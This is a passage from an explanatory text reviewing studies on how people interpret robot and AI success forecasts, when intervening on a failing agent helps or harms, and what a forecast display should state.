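In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed people kitchen tasks from published robot tests. Before watching each attempt, people might see the robot's estimated success rate, its record on a similar task, or a description of a likely failure. The rates presented as estimates were the robot's real success rates, so they were as accurate as the test data allowed.

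Of these types of information, only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. This is still a weak result, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right more often. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, since it inferred predictions from how strongly people agreed that they were confident of success and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

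In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people choose whether to let a simulated robot drive itself across a map with hidden craters, steer it themselves or abort the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on the rewards from 100 simulated runs.

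A success earned 5 bonus points, an abort 2 and a failure none, minus 0.1 for each move a person steered. So letting the robot drive was better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%. People can't tell from a report of "fair" confidence whether the chance is above or below 40%, but they could from a calibrated percentage.

Accurate reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports. People also aborted more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks rather than successes. They let the robot do more of the driving when it reported higher confidence, and they tended to do so even when the reports were random.

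People can learn to correct for a misleading number if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's stated confidence, judged whether its answer was right and immediately learned the truth. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI.

The hardest case was an AI that was more often wrong when it was more confident. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of people did not learn the pattern. A shaped critic can cause the same difficulty when it ranks A above B.

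These conditions were favourable because the confidence signal separated right from wrong answers well enough for an ideal observer to score 97%, and feedback came after every judgement. Someone supervising a robot may see only a few outcomes a day, and a software update can change the errors they have learned to allow for.

None of these experiments used a learned success-probability head, so they show how people respond to numbers of this kind but not how much a real head would improve people's decisions.

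### How accurate warnings can do harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software acts on predictions of failure. They trained a small language model to predict whether another model, working as an agent, would fail its task. When they paired steps from failing and successful attempts at new tasks, the predictor gave the step from the failing attempt a higher probability of failure in about 94% of pairs.

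When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the software intervened. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and another added a warning. On questions that required combining several facts, the best version left one agent's success rate at 70% and lowered another's from 57% to 55%. A third agent's rate fell from 64% to about 38%.

The damage becomes clear when each question's result is compared with and without intervention. For the second agent, one run of 100 questions gave these counts:

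| | Failed with intervention | Succeeded with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed unaided** | 35 | 7 (rescued) |
| **Succeeded unaided** | 11 (disrupted) | 47 |

The interventions rescued seven attempts and disrupted eleven, so successes fell from 58 to 54. The software intervened at least three times on 78 of the questions, but the agent had failed only 42 unaided, so at least 36 of those 78 were questions it could answer correctly without help. A predictor can rank attempts well and still put too many of them above the threshold.

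In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the software intervened before the agent could answer. The agent then started a search, which led to another intervention, and it eventually ran out of steps without answering. Vasudev and colleagues traced all the disruptions to interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away.

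Better predictions would have helped only a little. The agents seldom recovered after an intervention, so even if the software had intervened only in attempts that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better attempt would have added 7 to 11 points.

That last comparison suggests that some of the rescues and disruptions were luck. For the second agent, keeping the better of two attempts would raise success from 57% to 68%, so on about 11 questions in 100 the agent fails on one attempt and succeeds on the other. Two unaided runs would therefore also differ on many questions. A net loss of four successes could easily be chance, but a fall of 26 points is far too large to be.

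### When stepping in pays

Whether an intervention helps depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that the attempt will fail unaided
- r, the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues
- d, the share of successful attempts that it disrupts

The change in the success rate is the rescues minus the disruptions:

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when:

p > d/(r + d)

In the run above, r was 7/42, or 17%, and d was 11/58, or 19%. The intervention would have helped overall only if more than 53% of attempts were failing, but only 42% were.

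Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In a simulation of household chores, the second agent failed 89% of its pilot tasks. The interventions rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. The failure rate was above this threshold, so the pilot predicted a gain, and on the full set of 202 tasks the warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. They helped despite the high disruption rate because there were few successes to disrupt. The 56% figure is a rough estimate, since only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded unaided in a typical run.

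#### Taking over from the cup robot

Stepping in also costs time and attention. If that cost is c, as a fraction of the value of a success, the condition becomes:

p > (d + c)/(r + d)

Suppose a person who takes the cup from the robot delivers it 95% of the time, whatever the robot would have done. Then r is 95% and d is 5%. If taking over had no downside, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above 5%, as it is in all three states. If taking over has a downside equal to a fifth of the value of a delivery, the threshold rises to 25%. The person should then step in at A, where the chance of failure is 40%, and leave the robot alone at B and C, where it is 10%. Someone who watched the shaped critic and stepped in when its output was low would help at B before A.

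Calibration errors matter for this decision when they move the prediction across the threshold. If the head shows 85% at B instead of 90%, the person still makes the right choice, but if it shows 80% at A instead of 60%, they leave the robot alone when they should help.

Whether to intervene depends as much on the person's own skill as on the forecast. Someone who delivers the cup only 55% of the time should leave the robot alone even at A, where it succeeds 60% of the time. People may misjudge their own skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reported about as much confidence in their interventions as experts did (7.0 against 6.8), although in some scenarios the novices did worse than the robot would have done alone. The robot's forecast may also affect how people judge themselves, because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that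 people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the confidence an AI displays.

The rates r and d may vary during an attempt. Taking the cup while the robot is crossing the room may be easy, but grabbing it as the robot lowers it to the table could cause a spill. The pilot should therefore measure both rates at the moments when people would step in.

### What a display should state

A bare "90%" leaves out most of what a person needs to know. For the cup robot at C, a display could give these details:

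| Detail | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The full cup is standing on the table | Thinking that a half-empty cup would count |
| Policy | The current software, if nobody steps in | Reading 90% as the chance of success with help |
| Time horizon | By the end of this attempt, in about 6 seconds | Taking a short-term forecast for a final one |
| Calibration record | 176 successes in the last 200 unaided attempts with forecasts of 85–95% | Trusting a number that nobody has checked |

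The policy behind a prediction includes the behaviour of anyone else who affects the result, such as the opponents assumed in OpenAI Five's win forecasts. The strategy-game agent's reward bars also needed a label, because they described how the agent behaved during training, including its random moves.

A prediction between 0 and 1 still needs a precise definition, because it may not be the probability of an event. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a confidence score in this range, calculated from a robot's simulated results. The user sets a threshold for an acceptable result, such as finishing within 60 seconds, and the score gives more weight to results further from that threshold. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of finishing in time.

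A display should also show when the robot made its forecast. Conlon and colleagues warn that a forecast made before a task can go out of date if, say, debris falls in the robot's path. Their system makes a new forecast when the robot's observations differ too much from what its model predicted.

Calibration is harder to measure once people act on the forecasts. Suppose a person takes over every attempt with a forecast of 60% and delivers the cup 95% of the time. If the record counts those deliveries as the robot's successes, the forecasts will look far too low. Leaving out the takeovers also biases the record if people step in only when an attempt looks worse than its forecast, because the remaining attempts are easier. A team can avoid both problems by letting a random sample of attempts run without help, in a simulator or wherever a failure would do little harm.

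People want to see both forecasts and past results. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 31 people said they preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates, and many used both. They also wanted to know how the robot might fail. One person who watched a robot stacking soup cans worried that a can might fall onto a ceramic tile floor. People can't tell from a success percentage alone whether a failure would mean a harmless delay or a broken tile.

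Showing all of this at once could overwhelm people, as the two explanations together did in the strategy game. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. The cup robot's display could always show the percentage and the event, add a warning when taking over would be worthwhile, and show the full calibration record only on request.
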